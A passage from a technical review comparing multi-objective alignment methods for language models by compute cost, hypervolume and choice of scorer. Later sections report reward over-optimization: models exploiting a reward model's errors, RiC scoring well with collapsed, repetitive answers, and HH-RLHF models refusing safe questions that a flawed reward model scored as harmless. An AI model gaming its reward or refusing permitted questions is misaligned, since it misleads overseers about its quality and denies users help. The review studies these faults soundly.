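| UC-MOA, stored responses only | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| UC-MOA, one round of new responses | 2.4 | 10.1 |
| UC-MOA, two rounds of new responses | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| RiC | 5.7 | 20.3 |
| Rewarded Soups | 15.9 | 69.5 |
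| MORLHF | 216.9 | 726.5 |

UC-MOA with two rounds used about half as many GPU hours as RiC, and 1/64 as many as MORLHF on HH-RLHF. Each MORLHF model took 72.65 GPU hours, compared with 454.57 in the V100 experiments on the same dataset, which is 6.3 times as many. RiC took 6.5 times as many in the V100 experiments. The two methods train in very different ways, so the similar slowdown suggests that the hardware and software caused it. An A100 is nominally about 2.5 times as fast as a V100 at the usual half-precision arithmetic. The 8-bit quantization that Gu and colleagues used can slow training and may explain some of the remaining difference.

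Rewarded Soups does not fit this pattern, as its total differs by a factor of 13. If Cheng and colleagues trained the usual two PPO models for it, each took 34.75 GPU hours, less than half as long as a MORLHF model. In the other two papers that report times for both methods, the hours per model are almost equal. Cheng and colleagues therefore probably used different PPO settings for the two baselines, so the 726.5 hours for MORLHF is a less reliable baseline.

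Most of the remaining spread comes from the amount of data. Dividing by the number of prompts processed brings the A100 figures close together.

| MORLHF experiment | GPU type | Prompts processed per model | Hours per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO paper, BeaverTails | A100 | 30,000 | 0.31 |
| UC-MOA paper, HH-RLHF | A100 | 160,000 | 0.45 |
| MODPO paper, safety | A100 | 24,000 | 0.58 |
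| ParetoHqD paper, HH-RLHF | V100 | 160,000 | 2.84 |

The safety figure counts three passes over 8,000 prompts, and the HH-RLHF figures assume a single pass. With prompts counted this way, GPU hours per prompt on A100s vary by less than a factor of two. But GPU hours are only roughly proportional to the number of prompts. The Reddit dataset is about eleven times smaller than HH-RLHF, but MORLHF used only 3.3 times fewer GPU hours on it.

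Response length explains little of the difference in GPU hours between the safety and BeaverTails experiments, since both capped responses at about 128 tokens. It probably matters more for question answering, where Zhou and colleagues allowed 1,424 tokens for the prompt and response together, compared with 256 for safety. MORLHF and MODPO both took about 2.4 times as many GPU hours per model for question answering as for safety. A GPU-hour figure is therefore weak evidence of a method's efficiency unless another method ran on the same hardware and data.

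### When one run serves every preference

For N preference vectors, MORLHF requires N PPO runs. MODPO requires N runs that each use fewer GPU hours, plus the training of its margin reward models. MAESTRO, the PPO-trained model that is given the weights in its prompt, requires one run regardless of N.

That one run took 8.95 hours, slightly less than the 9.27 hours for a single MORLHF model. MAESTRO generates eight extra responses for every 64 it trains on, so it should need slightly more time, but shorter responses or ordinary variation between runs could explain the 3% difference. Conditioning does not always keep the hours this low. Panacea also trains one conditioned model with PPO, but it needed more than twice as many.

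Lee and colleagues did not time MODPO, but the earlier ratios allow an estimate. If a MODPO run uses 3.5 to 4.4 times fewer GPU hours than a PPO run, one model would take 2.1 to 2.7 GPU hours in their setup, and eleven would take 23 to 30. MODPO would use less compute than MAESTRO for up to three preference vectors and more from five onward. It would therefore save compute for a developer who wants one particular compromise, but not for one who wants the whole front. More objectives strengthen this conclusion, because a grid of weights in steps of 0.1 has 11 points for two objectives but 66 for three.

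ParetoHqD also trains a model for each preference vector, but its GPU time grows slowly with the number of vectors. Generating new responses takes 83.5% of its 55.87 hours, and it uses three models for this regardless of the number of vectors. Fine-tuning on 100 examples takes 0.56 hours, and the second stage uses half as many examples, so each additional vector adds about 0.84 hours. A front of 100 models would take about 130 hours on V100s, roughly the same as RiC's single model.

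Dividing ParetoHqD's total by the slowdown of 6.3 to 6.5 gives about 9 hours on A100s. By this rough conversion between different experiments, ParetoHqD, UC-MOA and MAESTRO each take between about 9 and 11 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of compute when a developer repeats it for every preference vector, but a single PPO run can use about as much as a low-compute offline method.

### COS-DPO conditions an offline model

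Conditioning works for offline training too. Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *COS-DPO*, give w to the model as an input and train it on the weighted DPO loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\Big[\sum_{j} w_j\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{(j)}(\theta,\mathbf{w})\Big]$$

Each objective's loss uses its own preference pairs. Each update draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, gives them to the model, and uses them to combine the losses. Small networks convert the weights into a mask over eight trainable vectors, which go in front of the prompt. The model can therefore receive any weights, including combinations it never saw in training.

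Ren and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the 83,400 records of PKU-SafeRLHF, at eleven preference vectors. They report times in seconds on a machine with eight A100s. The last column gives these times in GPU hours, assuming every run used all eight GPUs.

| Method | Models trained | Seconds | Hypervolume | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO losses | 11 | 94,156 | 0.1687 | 209 |
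| DPO soups | 2 | 17,139 | 0.1427 | 38 |
| COS-DPO | 1 | 8,520 | 0.1689 | 19 |

COS-DPO took almost the same time as one of the eleven separate runs (8,560 seconds) and had the same hypervolume as all eleven together. On the much smaller GPT-2, it was also about eleven times faster, with a 10% larger hypervolume. This removes the advantage in GPU hours that conditioning gives PPO over methods such as MODPO. The 19 hours are not directly comparable with MAESTRO's 8.95, because PKU-SafeRLHF has almost three times as many records as the BeaverTails training set has prompts.

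There is less evidence that the resulting front is good. Ren and colleagues computed hypervolume from the DPO losses on the two objectives, not from rewards for new responses. Their result shows that the conditioned model fits labeled pairs as well as separate models do, but a model can rank these pairs well and still write poor answers. They also didn't compare COS-DPO with PPO. COS-DPO optimizes weighted losses, an approach that MODPO outperformed in Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments.

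COS-DPO may also reduce tuning. Ren and colleagues prove that the optimal model for one KL coefficient, β, determines the optimal model for any multiple of it. Doubling β halves the log ratio between the trained and starting models, up to a constant for each prompt, so a developer could imitate a larger β without retraining. They demonstrated this on web-search ranking, not text generation. Language models generate one token at a time, so halving the log ratio at each token only approximates the effect of doubling β. It also requires running both models.

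### Costs outside the published counts

The largest omission may be supervised fine-tuning. The PPO methods in the MAESTRO experiments start from a model that has already had 20,000 steps of it. Lee and colleagues do not state whether their totals include this stage, but the totals appear to exclude it. The average GPU time per run is the same for eleven MORLHF runs as for two Rewarded Soups runs, to within a few thousandths of an hour. If the totals included a shared stage once, the average would be higher for the two Rewarded Soups runs.

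RiC has its own fine-tuning stage of 20,000 steps at the same learning rate, and its 20.12 hours presumably include that stage. If the same stage takes more than 11.2 hours for MAESTRO, and RiC did not also need the earlier SFT model, then MAESTRO takes more GPU hours than RiC in total. This is plausible, since UC-MOA's fine-tuning stage took 8.9 hours on HH-RLHF. Adding 11.2 hours to both MAESTRO's total and the total for eleven MORLHF runs would also reduce the ratio between them from 11.4 to about 5.6.

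Training reward models also takes GPU hours that reported totals can leave out. Gu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues all used public reward models that others had already trained. Zhou and colleagues leave margin reward models out of MODPO's GPU hours per model. This makes little difference to the total for the front in their safety test, because the harmlessness model used for the margin is also one of the six finished models. With more objectives, margin models can add more training time. In a ranking test by Ren and colleagues with five objectives and eleven preference vectors, MODPO took 27,060 seconds and weighted DPO losses took 14,649. MODPO's parameter total matches sixteen models instead of eleven, so its time apparently includes five margin models. COS-DPO needs no reward models if every objective has preference pairs.

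Offline methods also depend on data that someone has already generated and labeled. ParetoHqD's total includes generating new responses but probably not scoring the old ones, because selecting the best examples accounts for only 0.03% of the total, or about one minute. That is far too short to run two reward models over 160,000 responses. UC-MOA also needs its utility functions trained beforehand, and Cheng and colleagues warn that this can require a lot of computation, increasing with the number of functions and rewards.

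Tuning can easily take more GPU hours than the final run. Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for Panacea, which would take about 61 hours if each trial took as long as the reported run. For MORLHF, testing five KL coefficients at each of eleven preference vectors would take 55 runs, or about 510 hours at Lee and colleagues' rate. Five MAESTRO runs would take about 45 hours but would yield one coefficient for all preferences instead of one for each. Failed runs add to these totals, probably more for PPO than for DPO-based methods, because PPO can fail badly with settings that worked elsewhere.

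After training, a developer still has to store and serve the models. Gu and colleagues list having to store one model per preference as a limitation of ParetoHqD. LoRA greatly reduces this problem because the models can share the original weights. With the settings of Zhou and colleagues, the added matrices have about 67 million parameters, or 1% of a 7B model, so eleven sets take up about 11% as much space as the model. Multi-objective decoding (MOD) has the more serious disadvantage of having to run both PPO-trained models for every token it generates, while Rewarded Soups merges them first and runs only one. Training took 923.68 hours for both methods in the HH-RLHF experiments.

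## How hypervolume and front coverage affect the ranking

Fewer GPU hours are an advantage only if the resulting front is about as good. Most papers compare fronts by hypervolume, the area between a front and a reference point. A front that dominates another has the larger hypervolume for any reference point below both, but when fronts cross, the ranking can depend on where the researchers put the reference point, how many models they trained and which other methods they included.

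### How the reference point changes the winner

Suppose method A produces three models that score (1, 5), (3, 3) and (5, 1) on two objectives, and method B produces one model that scores (3.5, 3.5). B's model dominates A's (3, 3) model but neither of the other two.

| Reference point | Front A | Front A without (3, 3) | Front B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 13 | 9 | 12.25 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 6.25 |

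A has a slightly larger hypervolume than B when the reference point is (0, 0), but B's is clearly larger when it is (1, 1). This is because A's two end models add no area when measured from (1, 1). The model at (1, 5) is no better than the reference point on the first objective, so its rectangle has no width, and the rectangle for (5, 1) has no height. Moving the reference point closer to the front therefore favors methods with a good compromise over methods that reach the extremes. If both coordinates of the reference point are equal, A ranks first when they are below 0.25 and B ranks first when they are above it.

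As the middle column shows, removing just the model at (3, 3) makes A's hypervolume smaller than B's from both reference points. Yet nobody with access to both methods would use that model, because B has one that is better on both objectives.

Lee and colleagues set the reference point by taking the worst score that any method obtained on each objective and subtracting 10% of the range of scores. This rule gives every model some area, but it also makes the comparison between two methods depend on a third. With only A and B, the reference point is (0.6, 0.6), and B wins by 8.41 to 7.36. Adding a third method whose only model scores (0, 0), worse than every other model, moves the reference point to (−0.5, −0.5), and A wins by 18.25 to 16.

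The choice of reference point probably doesn't affect the main MAESTRO results. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO had the outermost front in the plots, and moving the reference point can't reverse a ranking when one front dominates the other. The choice is more likely to affect close results, such as MAESTRO's lead of less than 1% over Bone Soups on Reddit summaries.

### Five models against eleven

In the ParetoHqD experiments, Gu and colleagues scored MORLHF and MODPO on five preference vectors and the other methods on eleven. As a rough guide, if the models were evenly spaced along a straight front and the reference point were at the corner formed by the worst score on each objective, going from five models to eleven would raise the hypervolume by 20%. If the front bulged outward like a quarter circle, the gain would be about 12%. A more distant reference point would make the gain smaller.

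ParetoHqD's hypervolume was about twice MORLHF's and 48% larger than MODPO's, so the extra models explain only a small part of either gap. The same imbalance matters more in He and colleagues' experiments, which also used five vectors for MORLHF and eleven for MOC, their PPO-trained conditioned model. The extra vectors alone could produce MOC's 13% lead over MORLHF on harmlessness and helpfulness, but not its lead on humor and helpfulness, where its hypervolume was more than double MORLHF's.

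Gu and colleagues used five vectors for MORLHF and MODPO and eleven, including those five, for the other methods. They could have removed this imbalance by also computing every method's hypervolume on the shared five, which would have required no further training.

In the MODPO experiments, by contrast, each training run could contribute many points. Zhou and colleagues made three passes at each of six weights, with ten tests per pass, so they could draw each front from up to 180 candidates per method. Choosing the best of many noisy scores makes a front look better than it is. Both methods benefited from this, but a method with more erratic scores would benefit more.

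### Why hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable

Rewarded Soups, which averages PPO-trained models, has a hypervolume of 0.36 in the ParetoHqD experiments, 8.79 in the MAESTRO experiments on harmlessness and helpfulness, and 517 in one of the Panacea experiments. Most of this difference comes from the units. ParetoHqD normalized the rewards, while MAESTRO used the reward models' own scale. Panacea multiplied its reward models' outputs by 5 to match the scale of a public model. If the reference point is also multiplied by 5, a two-objective hypervolume becomes 25 times as large and a three-objective one 125 times as large.

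Percentage differences within one paper are safer to use, because multiplying all the scores on an objective by the same number changes every method's hypervolume by the same factor. They still depend on the reference point. In the earlier example, A's hypervolume is 6% larger than B's when the reference point is (0, 0) and 36% smaller when it is (1, 1).

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) trains several policies together to maximize a hypervolume computed from stored responses, so this hypervolume does not measure the quality of new responses. A policy's score on each objective is the average log-probability it gives to the stored responses, weighted by their rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues rescale this score to between 0 and 1 with an adjustable constant, z. A score of −z becomes 0, so the choice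 of z also sets the reference point.

The Panacea experiments nearly compared reinforcement learning with offline training directly. Zhong and colleagues trained PPO and DPO versions of the same conditioned model, from the same starting models and on the same dataset, but they scored the PPO version by the rewards of its new responses and the DPO version by its accuracy on labeled pairs. A DPO model gets a pair right if, relative to the starting model, it has raised the probability of the preferred response more than the probability of the rejected one.

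With Llama 1 as the base, the hypervolumes were 915.04 for PPO, measured in reward, and 0.322 for DPO, measured in accuracy, and there is no way to convert one to the other. Panacea's hypervolume was 77% larger than that of averaged specialist models in the PPO test and 1% larger in the DPO test, but these percentages are not comparable either, because a small gain in accuracy could correspond to a large gain in reward. The experiment therefore does not establish whether the PPO or DPO version gives users better responses.

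### What the companion measures add

The inner product is the average weighted reward across the preference vectors, scoring each model with the weights it was meant for. Unlike hypervolume, it can detect models that don't follow the stated preferences. Suppose A's three models serve users who put weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on the first objective. The models earn weighted rewards of 5, 3 and 5, an average of 4.33. If a bug swapped the first and last models, the hypervolume would still be 13, but the average would fall to 1.67.

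The inner product needs no reference point, but it depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score on one objective gives that objective more influence on the average and can change the ranking by inner product, but not the ranking by hypervolume.

Lee and colleagues also report the weighted reward at the worst-served preference and the gap between the best- and worst-served preferences. In the example, A has a higher inner product than B (4.33 to 3.5), but B has a higher weighted reward at the worst-served preference (3.5 to 3). B's gap is zero only because it gives every user the same model. Lee and colleagues warn about this and interpret the gap together with the other measures.

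On Reddit summaries, scored for quality and faithfulness, each of the four measures has a different winner. Higher is better except for the gap.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst-served preference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.256 |
| RiC | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.324 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
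| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 3.139 |

Panacea ranks last by hypervolume but first by inner product. The RiC row matters most for comparing offline methods with PPO. RiC is only 11% behind MAESTRO by hypervolume, but its inner product is about half that of the three leading methods, all of which use PPO. RiC has the smallest gap largely because even its highest reward for any preference is low, at about 1.08 (the sum of the last two columns), compared with 1.87 for MAESTRO.

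MAESTRO ranked first on all four measures for both pairs of BeaverTails objectives, so its lead there does not depend on the choice of measure. For harmlessness and helpfulness, however, its weighted reward at its best-served preference was only 1.92, compared with 2.19 for RiC, 2.33 for Rewarded Soups and 2.41 for Bone Soups. The gap between MAESTRO's best- and worst-served preferences is therefore small partly because its maximum is lower, and not only because its minimum is higher. The best-served preference is usually at one end of a front, so a developer who needs only a model that strongly favors one objective might do better with another method.

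Two other measures describe how the models spread out. Spacing measures evenness, and sparsity is usually the average squared distance between neighboring points. Lower values are considered better for both, but a narrower front can also lower them. If every model moved halfway toward the center of the front, the front would be half as wide, the spacing would halve, and the sparsity would fall to a quarter.

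Something similar may have happened in the PPO test of Panacea on Llama 2. Rewarded Soups had much lower sparsity (890 versus 5,333) and spacing (90 versus 276) than Panacea, but Panacea's hypervolume was 62% larger.

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) uses two measures of spacing that don't reward a narrow front. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the distances between neighboring points divided by their mean, and the gap ratio is the longest distance divided by the shortest. Neither measures how good the models are. On Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which an agent trades treasure against travel time, averaged models had an almost perfect gap ratio of 1.04, but their hypervolume was 20% below that of the SURF method because their evenly spaced points lay well inside the front.

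### Comparing rewards at equal KL divergence

A front can also look better only because its models have moved further from the starting model, so Zhou and colleagues treat low KL divergence from that model as another objective. Under this standard, a model with both a higher reward and a larger divergence than another does not dominate it.

Suppose model P has a weighted reward of 2.0 at a KL divergence of 3, and model Q has 2.4 at a divergence of 5. PPO and MODPO both aim to maximize reward minus β times divergence. At β = 0.5, P is better, scoring 0.5 to Q's −0.1. At β = 0.1, Q is better, scoring 1.9 to P's 1.7. Q's higher reward does not show that its training method is better, since P's method might also reach 2.4 at a divergence of 5.

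Plotting reward against KL divergence allows methods to be compared at equal divergence. MODPO's wins over MORLHF in question answering are clearer on this comparison than its lead on the safety task at β = 0.5, where its models also had higher KL divergence. Zhou and colleagues did not make this comparison for DPO soups or weighted DPO losses because, they said, these methods don't optimize the same goal, so MODPO's lead over them is based only on reward.

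Using the same β for every method does not guarantee the same divergence. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a conditioned model that ignores its stated weights. If training samples the weights of two objectives symmetrically, each objective has an average weight of 0.5 for this model, while a specialist model gives its one objective a weight of 1. At the same β, the penalty relative to each reward is therefore twice as strong for the conditioned model. A real conditioned model responds to the weights at least partly, so the true difference should be smaller. Comparing methods by measured divergence would avoid having to guess its size.

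Few papers account for KL divergence in the hypervolume. Jiang and colleagues calculate the hypervolume twice, once from the rewards alone and once after subtracting the KL penalty from each reward. SURF beat evenly spaced weights by 4.24 to 4.00 without the penalty and by 4.03 to 3.76 with it, so its higher score did not come from ignoring the penalty.

### Where linear weights place the models

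A small example shows why evenly spaced weights can produce unevenly spaced models. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the starting model gives each a probability of 50%. If w is the weight on the first objective, the optimal model picks the first response with probability

$$p = \sigma\Big(\frac{2w - 1}{\beta}\Big)$$

At β = 0.1, eight of the usual eleven models are bunched at the ends of the front. Four pick the first response at least 98% of the time, and four pick it at most 2% of the time. The other three pick it 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. Weights between about 0.445 and 0.555 cover the middle half of the front, and the usual grid has only one point in that range. At β = 1, the models are almost evenly spaced, but they pick the first response between 27% and 73% of the time, which is less than half of the full range. A real model answers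 many prompts with different reward gaps, which should make the bunching less severe.

SURF corrects the spacing by choosing new weights during training.

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a model for each, but only for a limited number of steps.
2. Score the models and add up the distances between neighbors, to estimate how far along the front each weight lies.
3. Choose new weights that should place the models at equal distances. To keep the weights stable, mix the new estimate with the previous one.
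4. Continue training the same models with the new weights, and repeat.

On Deep Sea Treasure, SURF more than doubled the hypervolume compared with evenly spaced weights. Jiang and colleagues also tested SURF on a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained with PPO to summarize Reddit posts. With the same number of training passes, SURF reduced the gap ratio from 5.9 to 2.9 and raised the hypervolume by 7%. The hypervolume gain was smaller than the standard deviation across the ten test batches, so it may be noise.

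Poorly placed weights can lower the hypervolume of either MORLHF or MODPO. The Qwen results suggest that better weights would not close a gap as large as the one between MORLHF and ParetoHqD, but this evidence is weak because the Qwen model is much smaller and the task is different.

Linear weights can also miss points where a front curves inward. Gu and colleagues had to build a subset of HH-RLHF with such a front, because the front of the full dataset curves outward. Missed points are less of a concern in theory for trained models. Jiang and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty and under some technical conditions, each set of weights has exactly one optimal model, and varying the weights reaches the whole front. Their result and the earlier proof by Zhong and colleagues both assume that the model can represent any distribution over responses.

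Zhong and colleagues trained the DPO version of Panacea with linear weights and with Tchebycheff scalarization, which considers only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal value and can reach parts of the front that curve inward. If linear weights had missed much of the front, Tchebycheff scalarization should have done better. It did slightly worse, with hypervolumes of 0.317 against 0.322 on Llama 1 and 0.334 against 0.337 on Llama 2. These hypervolumes are based on accuracy on labeled pairs, so the responses themselves could still differ.

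### When the objectives barely conflict

Some pairs of objectives conflict so little that there is not much of a Pareto front to measure. Lee and colleagues tested how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way, and the table gives their full results. The further the agreement rate is below 50%, the more the objectives conflict.

| Dataset | Objectives | Agreement | Rank correlation |
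|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humor and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | Humor and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit summaries | Quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Reddit summaries | Quality (second reward model) and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

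With the second quality model, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weight, so its front was a single point. Even MORLHF's front spread out only slightly.

Even when agreement is near 50%, the front may be longer than this, because a KL penalty limits how far a model can move from its starting point, and the model may still have to choose which of two unrelated rewards to improve. The agreement figure is therefore a useful warning, but a front from separately trained models is better evidence of how much the rewards conflict.

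If a front is very short, its hypervolume is close to the area of one rectangle, so the method with the best single model ranks first, and measures of spacing mostly reflect noise. Comparing methods on a pair of rewards with such a short front is almost the same as comparing them on one reward, and it provides little evidence about how they handle conflict. RiC trails MAESTRO by a large margin on harmlessness and helpfulness and by a small margin on Reddit summaries. The large gap is therefore a better guide to how the two methods handle a real trade-off.

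## Scoring by reward models, by AI judges and by people

Hypervolume and related measures depend on a score for each response, so a comparison of fronts is only as reliable as the scorer. If the scorer has the same faults as the training signal, a front can move outward without the responses improving. The MODPO, ParetoHqD and MAESTRO experiments used four kinds of scorer in total.

| Scorer | Where it was used | What it could favor |
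|---|---|---|
| The reward models that guided training | MODPO's question-answering tests, ParetoHqD's tests, MAESTRO's main tests | Methods that train directly on the scores, including PPO, RiC and ParetoHqD |
| An oracle (reward models that supplied the training labels) | MODPO's first safety test | Neither side by design, since PPO and MODPO both learn from the labels |
| Held-out reward models, which played no part in training | A re-scoring of MAESTRO and its baselines | Methods that depend least on the training scorer's errors |
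| AI judges | MODPO's second safety test | Methods whose style of answer the judge happens to like |

### What each scorer rewards

Reusing the training reward models for evaluation most obviously helps PPO, which optimizes for their scores throughout training. It also helps offline methods that choose their examples by score. Suppose half of the variation in a reward model's scores comes from real differences in quality and half from random error. Responses that score 2 points above average are then only about 1 point better than average. ParetoHqD fine-tunes on a small set of high-scoring responses, and RiC's later stage also keeps high scorers, so both learn from responses whose scores overstate their quality. If the errors follow a pattern, such as overly high scores for apologies, the fine-tuned model can learn that pattern, and its higher scores from the same reward model will then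 look like an improvement.

In their question-answering tests, Zhou and colleagues left best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, out of the main comparison. They called it an "unfair oracle" because the same reward models picked its answers and graded them. MORLHF, which trains with PPO, has a milder form of this advantage, but it still lost to MODPO in these tests.

Scoring with a reward model that was also used in training favors MODPO less than the other methods, because MODPO learns one objective from preference pairs. Gu and colleagues left MODPO out of their humor test because they lacked such pairs, so in their main test it presumably learned one objective from human labels, while the other methods trained on the scorer's own output. Reusing the scorer therefore can't explain why MODPO beat MORLHF in that test, but it could explain part of the lead that RiC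 and ParetoHqD had over MODPO.

Switching from a reward model to an AI judge usually changes the statistic as well as the scorer, from the average reward to the percentage of answers that beat the starting model's. Suppose method A improves every answer by 0.1 points, while method B improves 60% of answers by 2 points and makes the rest 0.5 points worse. B has the higher average gain, 1.0 points to 0.1, but a perfect judge would give A a win rate of 100% and B only 60%. Two methods can therefore rank differently on a reward plot and a win-rate plot even if both scorers agree about every answer.

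### Over-optimization in PPO and in DPO-style training

Training against an imperfect reward eventually raises the score without raising quality, a problem called reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and then optimized language models against the proxies. As the language models moved away from their starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

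The KL coefficient, β, controls how much damage an error can do. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, compare the optimal model for an estimated reward, r̂, with the optimal model for the true reward, r. For a given prompt, the two are related by

$$\frac{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)} \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\frac{\hat{r}(x,y) - r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

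If the estimated reward is 1 point too high for one response and correct for another, the first response becomes about 7 times too likely relative to the second at β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times too likely at β = 0.1. The formula describes the optimum for a mistaken reward, whichever algorithm reaches it, so it applies to both MODPO and MORLHF.

PPO keeps generating new responses, and some of them will be of a kind that the reward model overrates. An offline method never scores new responses, but it can overfit the stored ones. If a dataset contains a single label for a pair, the DPO loss keeps shrinking as the difference in log ratios grows and never reaches a minimum. The loss is 0.127 when β times the difference is 2, and 0.007 when it is 5. MODPO's margin doesn't prevent this, because it only shifts the loss by a fixed amount. A model that memorized its pairs could still reduce the loss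 by increasing the difference without limit, whatever the preference vector.

According to *Suan* (2026), identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, reduces overfitting to offline data by preventing the implied reward gap between two responses from growing without bound. But Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report that safety training still suffers from severe overfitting. They trace it to models understanding one response in a pair better than the other, and propose adjusting how strongly training acts on each.

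Overfitting to preference pairs and exploiting a reward model are different faults, but both can make quality rise and then fall as a model moves further from its starting point. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended the work of Gao and colleagues to DPO, IPO and a related method and found the same pattern, although none of these methods uses a separate reward model. Offline training therefore does not prevent over-optimization.

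Reward over-optimization is most likely to distort a comparison of fronts when the KL penalty is weak and the scorer is the training reward model. MODPO's better front under AI judges is useful evidence because Zhou and colleagues obtained it at the weaker of their two KL penalties, with judges that had played no part in training.

### MAESTRO and RiC under held-out reward models

Lee and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the scorer. They took the responses that every method had already generated for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, and scored them again with one new reward model for each objective.

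MAESTRO, the PPO-trained conditioned model, still had the outermost front on both datasets. RiC's front fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to RiC training a model to produce text that matches requested scores. The model learns what those particular reward models respond to, including their errors, and matching those errors doesn't raise its scores under a different scorer.

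The result is surprising because PPO also trains on the reward models' scores and searches for responses that score highly, so over-optimization could have hurt it at least as much. Lee and colleagues trained for only one pass with a fairly strong KL penalty, which may have stopped PPO before it exploited many of the reward models' errors. Over-optimization might hurt PPO more in a longer run or with a weaker penalty.

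RiC's fall on BeaverTails is also less dramatic because RiC already had the smallest hypervolume there under the training reward models. Lee and colleagues plot the held-out results but don't report hypervolumes, so they give no figure for how much further it fell. The test did not cover humor or summaries.

It also did not include MODPO or ParetoHqD. A new scorer is probably more likely to lower ParetoHqD's results than MODPO's, because ParetoHqD uses reward scores to choose all of its training examples and Gu and colleagues then evaluated it with the same reward models. Re-scoring their saved responses would require no further training and would show how much of ParetoHqD's large lead remains.

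### The refusal fault in the HH-RLHF harmlessness reward

The re-scoring also exposed a fault in the training reward model for harmlessness. When the preference vector put most of the weight on harmlessness, models trained on HH-RLHF refused safe questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out model gave them negative ones.

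This affected every method. On HH-RLHF, the half of each front that put more weight on harmlessness got worse on both objectives under the new scorers. The training reward model had learned from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where a refusal is often the better answer. It probably learned to score refusals as harmless whatever the question was.

The fault doesn't arise on BeaverTails, because its prompts really are harmful and refusing them is usually correct. Lee and colleagues therefore treat it as the cleaner of their two held-out tests.

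Gu and colleagues used the same harmlessness reward model on HH-RLHF, so high harmlessness scores on their fronts may also partly reflect needless refusals. This fault doesn't necessarily favor one method over another, but it changes what the front measures. A model that refuses harmless questions more often appears to trade helpfulness for harmlessness, even though its users get less help and no added safety.

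### Repetitive answers that score well

A reward model can also fail to penalize answers that any reader would reject. Gu and colleagues measured how often each method's output collapsed into repetition or a few words, averaged over the preference vectors.

| Method | Collapsed answers | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 7.03% | 0.7526 |
| MODPO | 13.99% | 0.5074 |
| Rewarded Soups | 31.29% | 0.3605 |
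| MORLHF | 35.39% | 0.3777 |
| RiC | 41.88% | 0.6325 |
| MOD | 49.71% | 0.3545 |

As before, an answer counts as collapsed if it has fewer than five words or repeats a phrase of one to four words more than three times. The rule must make some exception for common words, because otherwise a normal paragraph that used "the" four times would count as collapsed.

RiC had the second-largest hypervolume but also the second-highest collapse rate, so high reward scores can accompany unreadable text. For a typical preference vector, 42% of its answers collapsed, or about 840 of the 2,000 test prompts. When a user described a plan for extortion, RiC apologized and then asked the user three times to say more about the plan. The opening is polite and harmless, and ordinary pairs of answers may contain too few loops for a reward model trained on them to learn to penalize repetition.

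Reward scores did reflect quality to some extent, since the methods with the fewest collapsed answers, except for RiC, also had the largest hypervolumes. But RiC's result means that a high score doesn't guarantee a usable answer. This result and RiC's fall under the held-out scorers suggest that its hypervolume on HH-RLHF overstates its quality.

The collapse rate counts a blunt "No" to a dangerous request as collapsed, but not a fluent answer full of false statements. It is a check for broken text, so a low rate is a minimum requirement for a method and does not prove that its answers are good. ParetoHqD and MODPO had lower collapse rates than the PPO baselines in these experiments, although MORLHF started from a fine-tuned model whose answers already collapsed about as often.

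### Safe RLHF against SACPO

AI judges have also compared offline methods with Safe RLHF, a form of PPO for helpfulness and harmlessness that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Safe RLHF maximizes a helpfulness reward while keeping average safety above a threshold. Like MOPO, it enforces the threshold with an adjustable multiplier, λ, so training in effect maximizes helpfulness plus λ times safety. A λ of 1 gives the two objectives equal weight, and a λ of 4 puts 80% of the weight on safety. Each run produces a single model, with the λ reached at the end of training.

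The offline rival from Wachi and colleagues is called SACPO (Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization). It trains on one objective at a time:

1. Train the starting model with DPO on helpfulness pairs, using the KL coefficient β.
2. Take the resulting model as the new reference model.
3. Train it with DPO on harmlessness pairs, using the coefficient β/λ.

In theory, the result is the same as training on both objectives together. The optimal model for a sum of rewards multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp((r + λg)/β), where r is helpfulness and g is safety. This factor equals exp(r/β) times exp(λg/β), so training can apply the two parts one after the other. The two sets of pairs don't need to share prompts, whereas MODPO needs information about both objectives for the same responses.

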